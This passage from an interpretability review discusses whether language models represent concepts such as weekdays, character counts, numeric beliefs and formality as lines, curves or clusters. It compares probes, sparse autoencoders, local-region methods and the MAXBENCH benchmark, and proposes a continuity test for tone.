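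Gupta and colleagues then tested whether time of day filled the gaps between weekdays on the ring, since the "very early" and "very late" result suggested it might. In sentences such as "It was 9 pm on Monday", the hour moved a weekday's activation around the ring by at most 6.30°, while neighbouring weekdays were 44° to 60° apart. If the ring represented time evenly, midnight would be about 26° from midday. The shifts were in the direction Engels and colleagues had reported, but phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size.

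The model did represent the hour, but 99.8% of the variation between the average activations for different hours lay outside the weekday plane. In a steering test on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the weekday halfway to its neighbour changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push in the direction that separates late from early, with its component along the ring removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

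On a plot of tone, an activation for "slightly formal" might shift towards neutral while the model represents the word "slightly" in an unrelated direction. The shift alone wouldn't show which part of the activation affects the writing.

Sentences that were uncertain between two days didn't fill the gaps between the spokes either. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." and varied how strongly the wording favoured each day. As the odds became more even, activations moved inwards along the spoke of one of the two days. At even odds they were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain about the day, but no further from the nearest spoke. For days two or three apart, the activations formed two separate groups. The average of those groups would have been between the spokes, where there were hardly any activations.

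Gupta and colleagues studied ordinary text, using 16-token web excerpts that each ended in a weekday. At first the gaps between weekdays looked full, because the typical scatter within a weekday was 0.65 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring weekdays were about 0.90 radii apart. The researchers then replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six, and subtracted the average representation of the seven versions from each one. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, leaving seven distinct clusters. Most of the original scatter therefore came from earlier words, which had moved all seven weekdays within an excerpt in the same direction.

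This subtraction wouldn't hide a rotation around the ring, so it is a fair test of whether context moves Monday towards Tuesday. But the model's later layers receive the activation without this subtraction, so the gaps between weekdays are empty for those layers only if they can separate the weekday from the context. The test also misses any time given after the weekday, as in "Monday night", because the model computes the activation for "Monday" before it reaches "night".

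### Why the layer matters

Wurgaft and colleagues reported smooth changes from steering at layer 28, close to the output. Gupta and colleagues also found smooth changes at that layer, but when they steered the weekday token at layer 2 on the same kind of prompts, the output changed in stages.

Steering near the output can produce a smooth change between two unrelated words, even if no concept lies halfway between them. The score for each word is then close to a linear function of the activation, so moving in a straight line from "spoon" to "Tuesday" changes the log-odds between them at a steady rate. If the log-odds run from −6 to 6, the probability of "Tuesday" rises smoothly from 0.25% through 50% to 99.75%. Steering earlier lets later layers either treat the halfway point as a separate value or push it towards one of the ends.

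Neither result shows that the circle is an illusion, as Gupta and colleagues say. They also cite *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht et al., 2026), which reports that Llama uses base-10 addition for sums about cyclic concepts. This finding is compatible with the intervention by Engels and colleagues if the model reads the starting day from the circle and then does the sum in base 10.

Engels and Michaud, two of the researchers who found the circles, commented on a draft of the challenge, though that doesn't mean they agree with it. Gupta and colleagues themselves say it is uncertain whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. They also say clusters may be especially easy to find for weekdays because there are only seven, and suggest testing a continuous concept such as colour.

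Clusters can lie along a line or a curve, so finding them also doesn't show how many directions a concept needs. Seven clusters arranged in a circle need at least two directions, while three clusters for casual, neutral and formal prose could all lie on one line.

### Character counts

Character counts have many more values than weekdays. To predict the next line break in text with a fixed line width, a model has to track how many characters have appeared since the last one. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose wrapped at maximum widths from 15 to 150 characters.

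Gurnee and colleagues trained a single linear probe that predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, which would mean a typical error of about five characters if all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common. They also trained a classifier with a separate direction for each of the 150 counts, and its typical error was also five characters. The count therefore looks one-dimensional when judged only by probe accuracy.

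But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count, the 150 averages formed a twisting curve. Capturing 95% of their variance took six principal axes. Replacing the part of an activation in these six dimensions with the average for another count was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. Removing these dimensions substantially harmed predictions only where the next token was a line break.

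A dictionary method similar to a sparse autoencoder described the same curve with ten features. One was active for counts of roughly 35 to 55 characters and another for 45 to 65, so a count of 50 activated both. Combinations of neighbouring features reproduced the average activations well, apart from slight kinks near the features. Gurnee and colleagues consider the ten features and the single curve both valid descriptions of the same representation.

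Ten features therefore don't imply ten separate states. This case differs from the weekdays because there are texts with every count in between, and the averages for those counts lie along the curve. If a dictionary had separate features for chatty, neutral and legalistic prose, we would still have to check whether texts with a tone in between activated two of them at once.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the bending. One is that a curve can keep neighbouring counts apart without making some vectors far longer than others. If 150 counts were equally spaced along a ray from the origin, the last would be 150 times as far out as the first, which is a problem because the model repeatedly rescales its activations to a standard length.

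The other reason for the curve is that the model has to compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two vectors by a dot product. If each quantity were a single number, the dot product would be their ordinary product, which keeps rising with the count and has no peak near the end of the line. With curves, the head can rotate one to line up with the other, so that the score peaks when the count is slightly below the width. The researchers found several heads that did this with different offsets.

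Formality may not need such precision. A model might compare a draft sentence's formality with that of the letter so far, but it probably doesn't need 150 levels to do so. For the number of characters remaining, which has a shorter range, two principal axes captured 92% of the variance. A formality scale with few useful levels might curve only slightly.

### Beliefs about a number

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a quantity that a model has to estimate from evidence. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution. When the standard deviation was fixed at 100 and the mean varied between 300 and 700, the activations formed a smooth curve. Varying the standard deviation instead gave another curve, roughly at right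 angles to the first.

The researchers trained a linear classifier to choose between nine values of the mean. Its accuracy was 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. The mean can therefore be read linearly, but no single direction works throughout the range. Each value had its own probe direction, and these directions changed gradually as the mean increased. A probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 worked on nearby pairs of values but did worse the further the pairs were from those it was trained on.

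A formality probe trained only on slangy and neutral texts might fail in the same way on neutral and legalistic ones. This is easy to test, and the test doesn't require deciding how far apart the levels of formality are.

Sarfati and colleagues also compared steering along a straight line with steering along the curve. They started from activations for a mean of 300 and moved them towards the average activations for a mean of 700. On the straight path, the predicted mean reached 500, but the predictions became much more spread out. Along the curve, the mean changed while the standard deviation stayed much closer to 100.

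A mixture of extremes can have the right average without containing many intermediate values. For example, if half of the predictions came from a bell curve centred on 300 and half from one centred on 700, both with a standard deviation of 100, the overall mean would be 500 and the overall standard deviation 224.

The model's own activations don't always follow the curve either. When the mean of the numbers in a list switched abruptly from 300 to 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predictions widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. So the model became temporarily less certain instead of confidently predicting 400, then 500, then 600. A text that changes register halfway might likewise produce activations unlike those for consistently neutral prose.

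The two curves also interact. Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the activation for any combination of mean and standard deviation by adding a shift along each curve, but the predictions did not match the actual average activations. Du and colleagues similarly found that tone changes the difference between positive and negative text. Sarfati and colleagues left natural language to later work, noting that continuous scales are harder to find there.

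### A continuity test for tone

These experiments suggest three checks for a graded tone such as formality: whether intermediate degrees occur in ordinary text, whether their activations lie between those of the extremes, and whether moving an activation there makes the model write prose with an intermediate tone.

A sentence might be rated neutral because it is plain throughout or because it combines an impersonal construction with slang. If a researcher averages the activations of all the tokens, the average for the mixed sentence could fall halfway between formal and casual even if no individual token does. The test therefore needs sentences that are plain throughout and a check on individual tokens.

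Researchers could then have several people write each message at five levels of formality. Subtracting the average representation of the five versions from the representation of each one would remove most of the effect of topic, as Gupta and colleagues did by swapping weekdays. Researchers could also test whether the same pattern holds outside the experiment, using ordinary texts that readers have rated for formality.

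To test whether the scale bends, one can compare the neutral average with the midpoint between the formal and casual averages. As in the earlier count of dimensions, sampling error would make the two points differ even if the scale were straight. One remedy is to calculate the gap separately from two halves of the texts and take the dot product of the results. The errors in the two halves are unrelated, so they contribute zero on average, while a real gap contributes its squared length. A straight scale could also produce a real gap if neutral were closer to one end, so the researcher should remove the part of each gap that lies along the line from casual to formal before taking the dot product.

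Testing whether neutral texts lie between casual and formal ones requires looking at the positions of individual texts as well as their average. Suppose casual texts lie at −1 and formal texts at 1 along some direction. If half of the neutral texts were at each end, their average would be zero, just as it would be if they all lay near the middle. But their standard deviation would be 1, while texts in the middle would be spread only by noise.

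For the last check, the researcher would move activations from casual to formal along two paths, one straight and one through the neutral average. The table gives the simplest predictions for steering at an early layer on a scale with three recognisable registers.

| Arrangement | Where texts lie | Straight path | Path through the neutral average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous straight scale | All along the line | Gradual change | The same gradual change |
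| Continuous curve | All along a bend | May skip neutral or become unnatural | Gradual change if the path follows the bend |
| Clusters on a line | In three groups on the line | Changes in stages | The same stages |
| Clusters off a line | In three groups at the corners of a triangle | May jump from casual to formal | Changes in stages, with neutral in between |

Steering at both early and late layers would help distinguish these cases, since late steering may be smooth in all of them. If the output changes in steps, repeating the test with different prompts would also help, because vocabulary alone can create a step. For example, a model choosing between "dad" and "father" may have no word halfway between them.

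If half of the outputs score 2 out of 7 for formality and half score 6, the average is 4, the same as if every output scored 4. The rising average ratings in the emotion-steering experiments therefore don't show whether moderate steering produced moderately joyful texts or a mixture of joyful and ordinary ones. To find out, readers would need to rate each output separately.

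## Methods that look for a concept's shape without assuming one direction

The continuity test starts from a scale that the researcher has already chosen. For tones with no agreed order, the researcher has to rely more on the method to find the shape, and the choice of method can determine how many dimensions are found. A linear probe with one output computes w · x + b, where x is the activation, so training it gives one direction w whatever shape the concept has. A sparse autoencoder can instead overcount, because each of its dictionary entries is a single direction and it may split one smooth scale across dozens of them. Two researchers studying formality in the same model could therefore report one dimension if they used the probe and several dozen if they used the autoencoder.

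### How a dictionary covers a curve

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a dictionary could represent a curve. Suppose a model represents formality as a curved path in a plane. A dictionary could capture the path with two entries that span the plane and whose strengths change gradually from slang to legal prose. It could shatter the path into separate entries for slang, plain prose and legal prose, with only one active at a time. Or it could dilute the path among a dozen overlapping entries, several of which are active for any one text. All three dictionaries could reconstruct the activations with equal accuracy.

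For a concept that spans k dimensions, capture means that one fixed set S of at most k entries satisfies

‖x − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖ ≤ ε

for every point x on the curve. The sum runs over the entries in S, dᵢ is an entry's direction, zᵢ is its strength and ε is the permitted error. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised method achieves this if k entries already span the right subspace, the reconstruction is accurate and no two entries in the dictionary have a cosine of 1/(2k − 1) or more, ignoring sign. The limit is 0.33 for a plane and 0.09 for a curve that spans six dimensions, as the character counts roughly do. Trained dictionaries often break this condition, since the entries that Engels and colleagues grouped to find the weekday circles were similar to each other.

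The proof also allows negative strengths, which a sparse autoencoder doesn't have. With only positive strengths, two entries can cover less than half of a circle centred on the origin, so a full circle needs at least three. A scale with two ends, such as formality, could still fit between two entries, so capture is more plausible for formality than for weekdays.

In a test on artificial data built from known shapes, the result depended on how many entries the autoencoder could use at once. Each data point was the sum of points from four shapes, drawn from a set of 48 that included circles, spheres and line segments. The autoencoder captured the shapes best with an intermediate number of active entries. With too few, it broke them into pieces, and with more, it spread them thinly across entries. A training setting can therefore affect whether the same concept appears as a few entries or many.

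Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 entries. They tested nine concepts: temperature, colour, age, location, weekday, year, sentence length, political bias and formality. For each concept, they added the most useful entries one by one and measured how much of the concept's variance the chosen entries could reconstruct. On average, the score kept improving well after the number of entries passed the number of dimensions the concept spanned, which showed that the dictionaries had spread the concepts across more entries than necessary.

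For example, some entries for years were active for a particular decade, while others were active for a particular final digit and so switched on every ten years. A researcher who found only one of the final-digit entries might not realise that it was part of a representation of time.

Formality is the concept closest to tone here, but the evidence about it is thin. The paper used 1,000 texts from an existing formality dataset and labelled the concept's geometry a line. Age has the same label, but Wurgaft and colleagues found that ages follow a strongly bent path in this model, so "line" probably describes the order of the values rather than a straight path. The reconstruction scores are averages over concepts, so they don't show how many entries formality needed.

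Bhalla and colleagues compared different autoencoders and found that the individual entries matched poorly, but the positions the entries jointly assigned to points on a given curve matched well. This suggests that the shape is more reliable than the entries. It fits less easily with the theory of atomic features, which treats the entries as the stable units, although that theory's tests used text-embedding models.

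### Finding the entries that belong together

If a dictionary has split a concept, a researcher can try to put it back together. Engels and colleagues grouped entries by cosine similarity, but entries that cover distant parts of a curve may point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which entries are active together. They set sᵢ to 1 if entry i is active and −1 if it isn't, and fit the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

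p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

hᵢ accounts for how often entry i is active overall. Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly entries i and j tend to be active together, or not to be active together, after controlling for all the other entries. J should be positive between entries that capture a curve and negative between entries that shatter it. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative values, which makes the groups harder to find.

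The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without using labels. It also found a group that tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. The Ising values separated colours, weekdays and temperatures more clearly than cosine similarity did. That comparison used only three entries per concept, which the researchers had selected with labels, so it is a small test of a method meant for tens of thousands of entries.

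For tone, a positive J would also be ambiguous. Apologetic and formal wording often occur together in business letters, so a positive J could mean that two entries belong to one concept, or only that writers tend to combine two separate concepts.

To check whether the curves affect the model's output, Bhalla and colleagues steered along five of them, for temperature, age, year, colour and weekday. For temperature, they grouped activations by degrees Fahrenheit, averaged each group and moved an activation in short straight steps from one average to the next. The probabilities of words such as "freezing", "nice" and "burning" changed smoothly and in a sensible order. The same happened with the other concepts.

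The paper plots these changes without scoring them, and it doesn't compare the path with a straight line between the two extremes. Smoothness is also hard to interpret at layer 19 of 32, because Gupta and colleagues found that steering weekdays produced smooth changes near the output and abrupt ones near the input.

### A probe that chooses what to predict

An ordinary probe learns to predict a number that the researcher has fixed, such as a formality rating. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, lets the probe choose the number too. If z is a text's rating, the probe looks for a function f(z) that a linear readout of the activation can predict well. It does this by minimising

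Σ (f(zᵢ) − w · xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂∫ f″(z)² dz

The first term is the prediction error. The second discourages large weights, and the third discourages functions that aren't smooth. The values of f must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because otherwise the probe could eliminate the error by setting f to zero everywhere. The probe then fits more functions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

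A second step finds a direction uₖ for each function by regressing the activations on its values. The estimated curve is then

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

Suppose formality runs evenly from −1 to 1. If the model represents it on a straight line, the probe should find only one function it can predict, f₁(z) = z, up to scale. If the line bends into a parabola, the probe should also find a second function, based on z², that is high at both ends and low in the middle. A single-output probe trained on the ratings would find only the first direction in both cases.

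This approach doesn't need an agreed distance between degrees of formality. If the model places "stiff" much closer to "legalistic" than the raters do, f₁ can stretch or compress the scale to match, and a straight representation would still need only one function.

The researcher chooses how many functions the probe fits. Modell kept adding functions until the probe could no longer predict them on new data, as measured by R². An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and zero means predictions no better than always guessing the average. The number of functions with R² above zero estimates the dimension of the span, which can be higher than the intrinsic dimension because a bent curve with an intrinsic dimension of one can need several functions.

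The number of dimensions found also depends on the amount of data. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, a scale is a sum of waves whose variances keep shrinking, so a larger dataset would reveal more of them. There may be no final count, and the size of each wave's contribution is more useful than the total.

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B, using the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books and the coordinates of 17,381 places in the United States. Modell trained the probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. For release dates, the most predictable function was close to the year itself, but others were predictable too. Five of them, rotated to make them easier to interpret, roughly separated the decades, with R² values between 0.34 and 0.44. For places, three functions were much more predictable than the rest, even though a map has only two coordinates. The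 best of the three was more predictable than either latitude or longitude, so the model didn't represent the standard coordinates most clearly.

Steering with the probe's curve for dates could also change the model's answers. Modell fitted a curve in three dimensions, added the vector for a target year at the end of a work's title and measured how often the model answered within two years of the target. Steering worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on when the work came out, and had no effect by layer 20. The experiment compared steering only with no steering, not with steering along a single straight direction for time. Such a direction might have worked about as well, because the first function was nearly the year itself, so the result doesn't show that the extra dimensions mattered.

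The paper mentions emotion only as a possible application. Testing it would require describing each text with numbers, such as its valence and arousal. The probe also relies on the concept being independent of everything else in the text. If the neutral texts in a formality dataset came mostly from encyclopaedias, the probe could find a function that peaks at neutral because of their subject matter, which would make a straight scale look curved.

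### Regions with their own directions

The methods so far describe a concept with directions that apply throughout the space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the space into regions and give each region its own set. They use a mixture of factor analysers, which describes an activation in region k as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

Here μₖ is the region's centre, the columns of Wₖ are its local directions, and z gives how far the activation lies along each one. The method needs no labels, and it learns the regions and their directions together by maximizing the probability of the observed activations.

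They trained versions with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activations from each of several layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Some regions covered a broad theme, such as films, and others covered one word in different contexts, such as "National" in the names of museums, sports leagues and committees. The regions tended to group activations by individual word in Gemma and by meaning in Llama, so tone could be easier to find with this method in one model than in the other.

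Emotions took up several neighbouring regions, including one for happiness and one for surprise. Shafran and colleagues also took 670 regions and used a language model to check whether each region's three nearest neighbours shared its theme. At least one did for 61% of the regions, and all three did for 20%. This supports the idea that a broad concept can extend over several regions, but it doesn't show whether those regions lie along a line, a curve or neither.

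We also can't use the number of local directions to tell whether a concept has one dimension or several, because Shafran and colleagues set it to 10 for every region to keep training manageable. A region of polite texts would have 10 local directions regardless of how many dimensions politeness has.

Causal tests suggest that both the centres and the local directions matter. When used to change which continent Gemma associated with a place, the method scored 86%, compared with 72% for a sparse autoencoder and 84% for distributed alignment search, which uses labels. The method did as well using only the centres. But on a task that involved tracking the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, using only the centres lowered its score from 80% to 39%. Researchers looking for tone would therefore need to examine both.

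Steering towards a region's centre also worked better than steering with a sparse autoencoder's entries in most settings. Its median score was roughly twice as high in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at one of the two Llama layers. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either method.

Shafran and colleagues also report that 96% of their decomposition was interpretable, weighted by the length of each part, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders. These figures aren't directly comparable, because graduate students judged local offsets by whether an activation's neighbours had something in common, while a language model judged dictionary entries by whether their existing descriptions fitted the text. The simpler decomposition may also leave more out. When Bhalla and colleagues trained the same kind of mixture, it accounted for about 55% of the variance, while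 the standard sparse autoencoders all accounted for at least 84%.

For tone, a more basic problem is that a region describes the whole activation. A formal text about trains and a formal text about restaurants may lie in different regions because their subjects differ. If every combination of eight tones and 100 topics had its own region, the dictionary would need 800 regions, and none would represent a tone by itself. Bhalla and colleagues prove a similar result for dictionaries made of points. When an activation is the sum of two concepts, the learned points represent combinations of the two rather than either concept alone.

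### A benchmark for concepts with many values

Each of these papers uses its own tests, which makes the methods hard to compare. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on ten methods, using concepts with many possible values: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, weekdays and years. They call a representation complete if it contains all the information about the concept, and exclusive if it contains nothing else.

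To measure these properties, they draw random points from a representation, move the model's activation towards each point and read what the model writes. If a representation of animals is exclusive, every point should produce text about animals. If it is also complete, the points together should produce text about many kinds of animal. A concept score measures exclusivity and a diversity score measures completeness, each from 0 to 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these two scores and the scores for fluency and following instructions, so one poor score pulls it down.

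| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |
| One direction, difference of means | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| One direction, trained for steering | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Sparse autoencoder entries | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| One local region | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Subspace from differences between group averages | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
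| Subspace from principal axes | 1.58 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Random points around the concept's average | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

Subspaces outperformed single directions in all four models, and Appapogu and colleagues conclude that a single direction doesn't represent such concepts well. The separate scores make that conclusion less certain. If a single direction had missed much of each concept, its diversity score should have fallen furthest below the subspace's. But the difference-of-means direction scored 1.34 to 1.42 on diversity, only a little below the best subspace method's 1.41 to 1.53. The gap was much larger in the concept score, which was 0.40 to 0.75 for the direction and 0.94 to 1.64 for the subspace.

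A difference in set-up could explain much of that gap. The subspaces were centred on the concept's average activation, while the single directions passed through the origin. Appapogu and colleagues describe sampling positions along a direction from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half of the points would lie on the side away from the concept. When the researchers removed the offset from the subspaces, their scores fell too.

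The number of directions mattered much less. With the offset in place, scores changed little as the subspace grew from one dimension to 16, so the benchmark gives little reason to prefer ten directions to one. The centre alone wasn't enough in the three larger models, though, as the last row of the table shows.

The curved method fits a smooth curve through the average activations for a concept's values, taken in order. Weekdays and years have an order, but animals don't, and Appapogu and colleagues report results for the curve only on weekdays. It scored 1.93 in Gemma 3 27B, 1.71 in Llama and 1.73 in Qwen, against 1.84, 1.80 and 1.72 for a flat subspace found by factor analysis. However, the curve was fitted to all seven days, but the subspace wasn't. When both were fitted with some days left out, the curve scored 1.84, 1.69 and 1.64, no better than the subspace in any of the three models.

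The benchmark has no tone concept. Its curved method could represent degrees of formality, which already have an order, but someone would have to put tones such as warm, sarcastic, restrained and enthusiastic in order before it could represent them. Scoring the results would also be harder, because a judge can't list a text's tones in the same way as the animals it mentions.

### What the methods would do with eight tones

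The following comparison is based on how the methods work, not on experimental results. Suppose a researcher describes many events, each in the same eight tones. One model might represent the tones as points along a single straight line, while another might represent each tone with its own direction. A useful method should give different results for the two models.

| Method | Tones on one straight scale | A separate direction for each tone | Most likely error |
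|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for formal against casual | One direction | One direction | Missing how the other tones differ |
| Sparse autoencoder | One entry or many | Many entries | Counting entries as dimensions |
| Modell's probe | One predictable function | Seven predictable functions | Mistaking topic or vocabulary for tone |
| Local regions | Regions that mix tone with topic | Regions that mix tone with topic | Splitting a tone among many regions |
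| Subspace around an average | As many directions as the researcher requests | As many directions as the researcher requests | Including blends that no text has |

Only Modell's probe clearly separates the two cases. The tone labels have no order, so the researcher would drop the penalty on wiggly functions and let f assign any number to each tone. The probe then becomes a version of linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to find the directions that best separate known groups. With eight tones, it can find at most seven such directions. If the tones lie on one scale, the eight numbers would also give their order.

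A result of two functions would be ambiguous, because the tones could lie along one curved path or vary independently in formality and warmth. Plotting the eight averages might help distinguish a path from a scatter over a plane, but eight points are few for judging a shape. Ratings of individual texts would give many more points.

The amount of data is also a concern. Modell suggests that state-of-the-art models may need tens of thousands of examples. Writing up both outcomes of Du and colleagues' 221 events in eight tones would give 3,536 texts, fewer than the 4,096 numbers in one Llama activation. The researcher would first have to reduce the activations to their main principal axes, which might mostly describe the events rather than the tones. Subtracting each event's average across the eight tones before the reduction would remove most of the variation between events. The training and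 test texts should also come from different events, because otherwise the probe could score well by recognising wording shared by versions of the same event.
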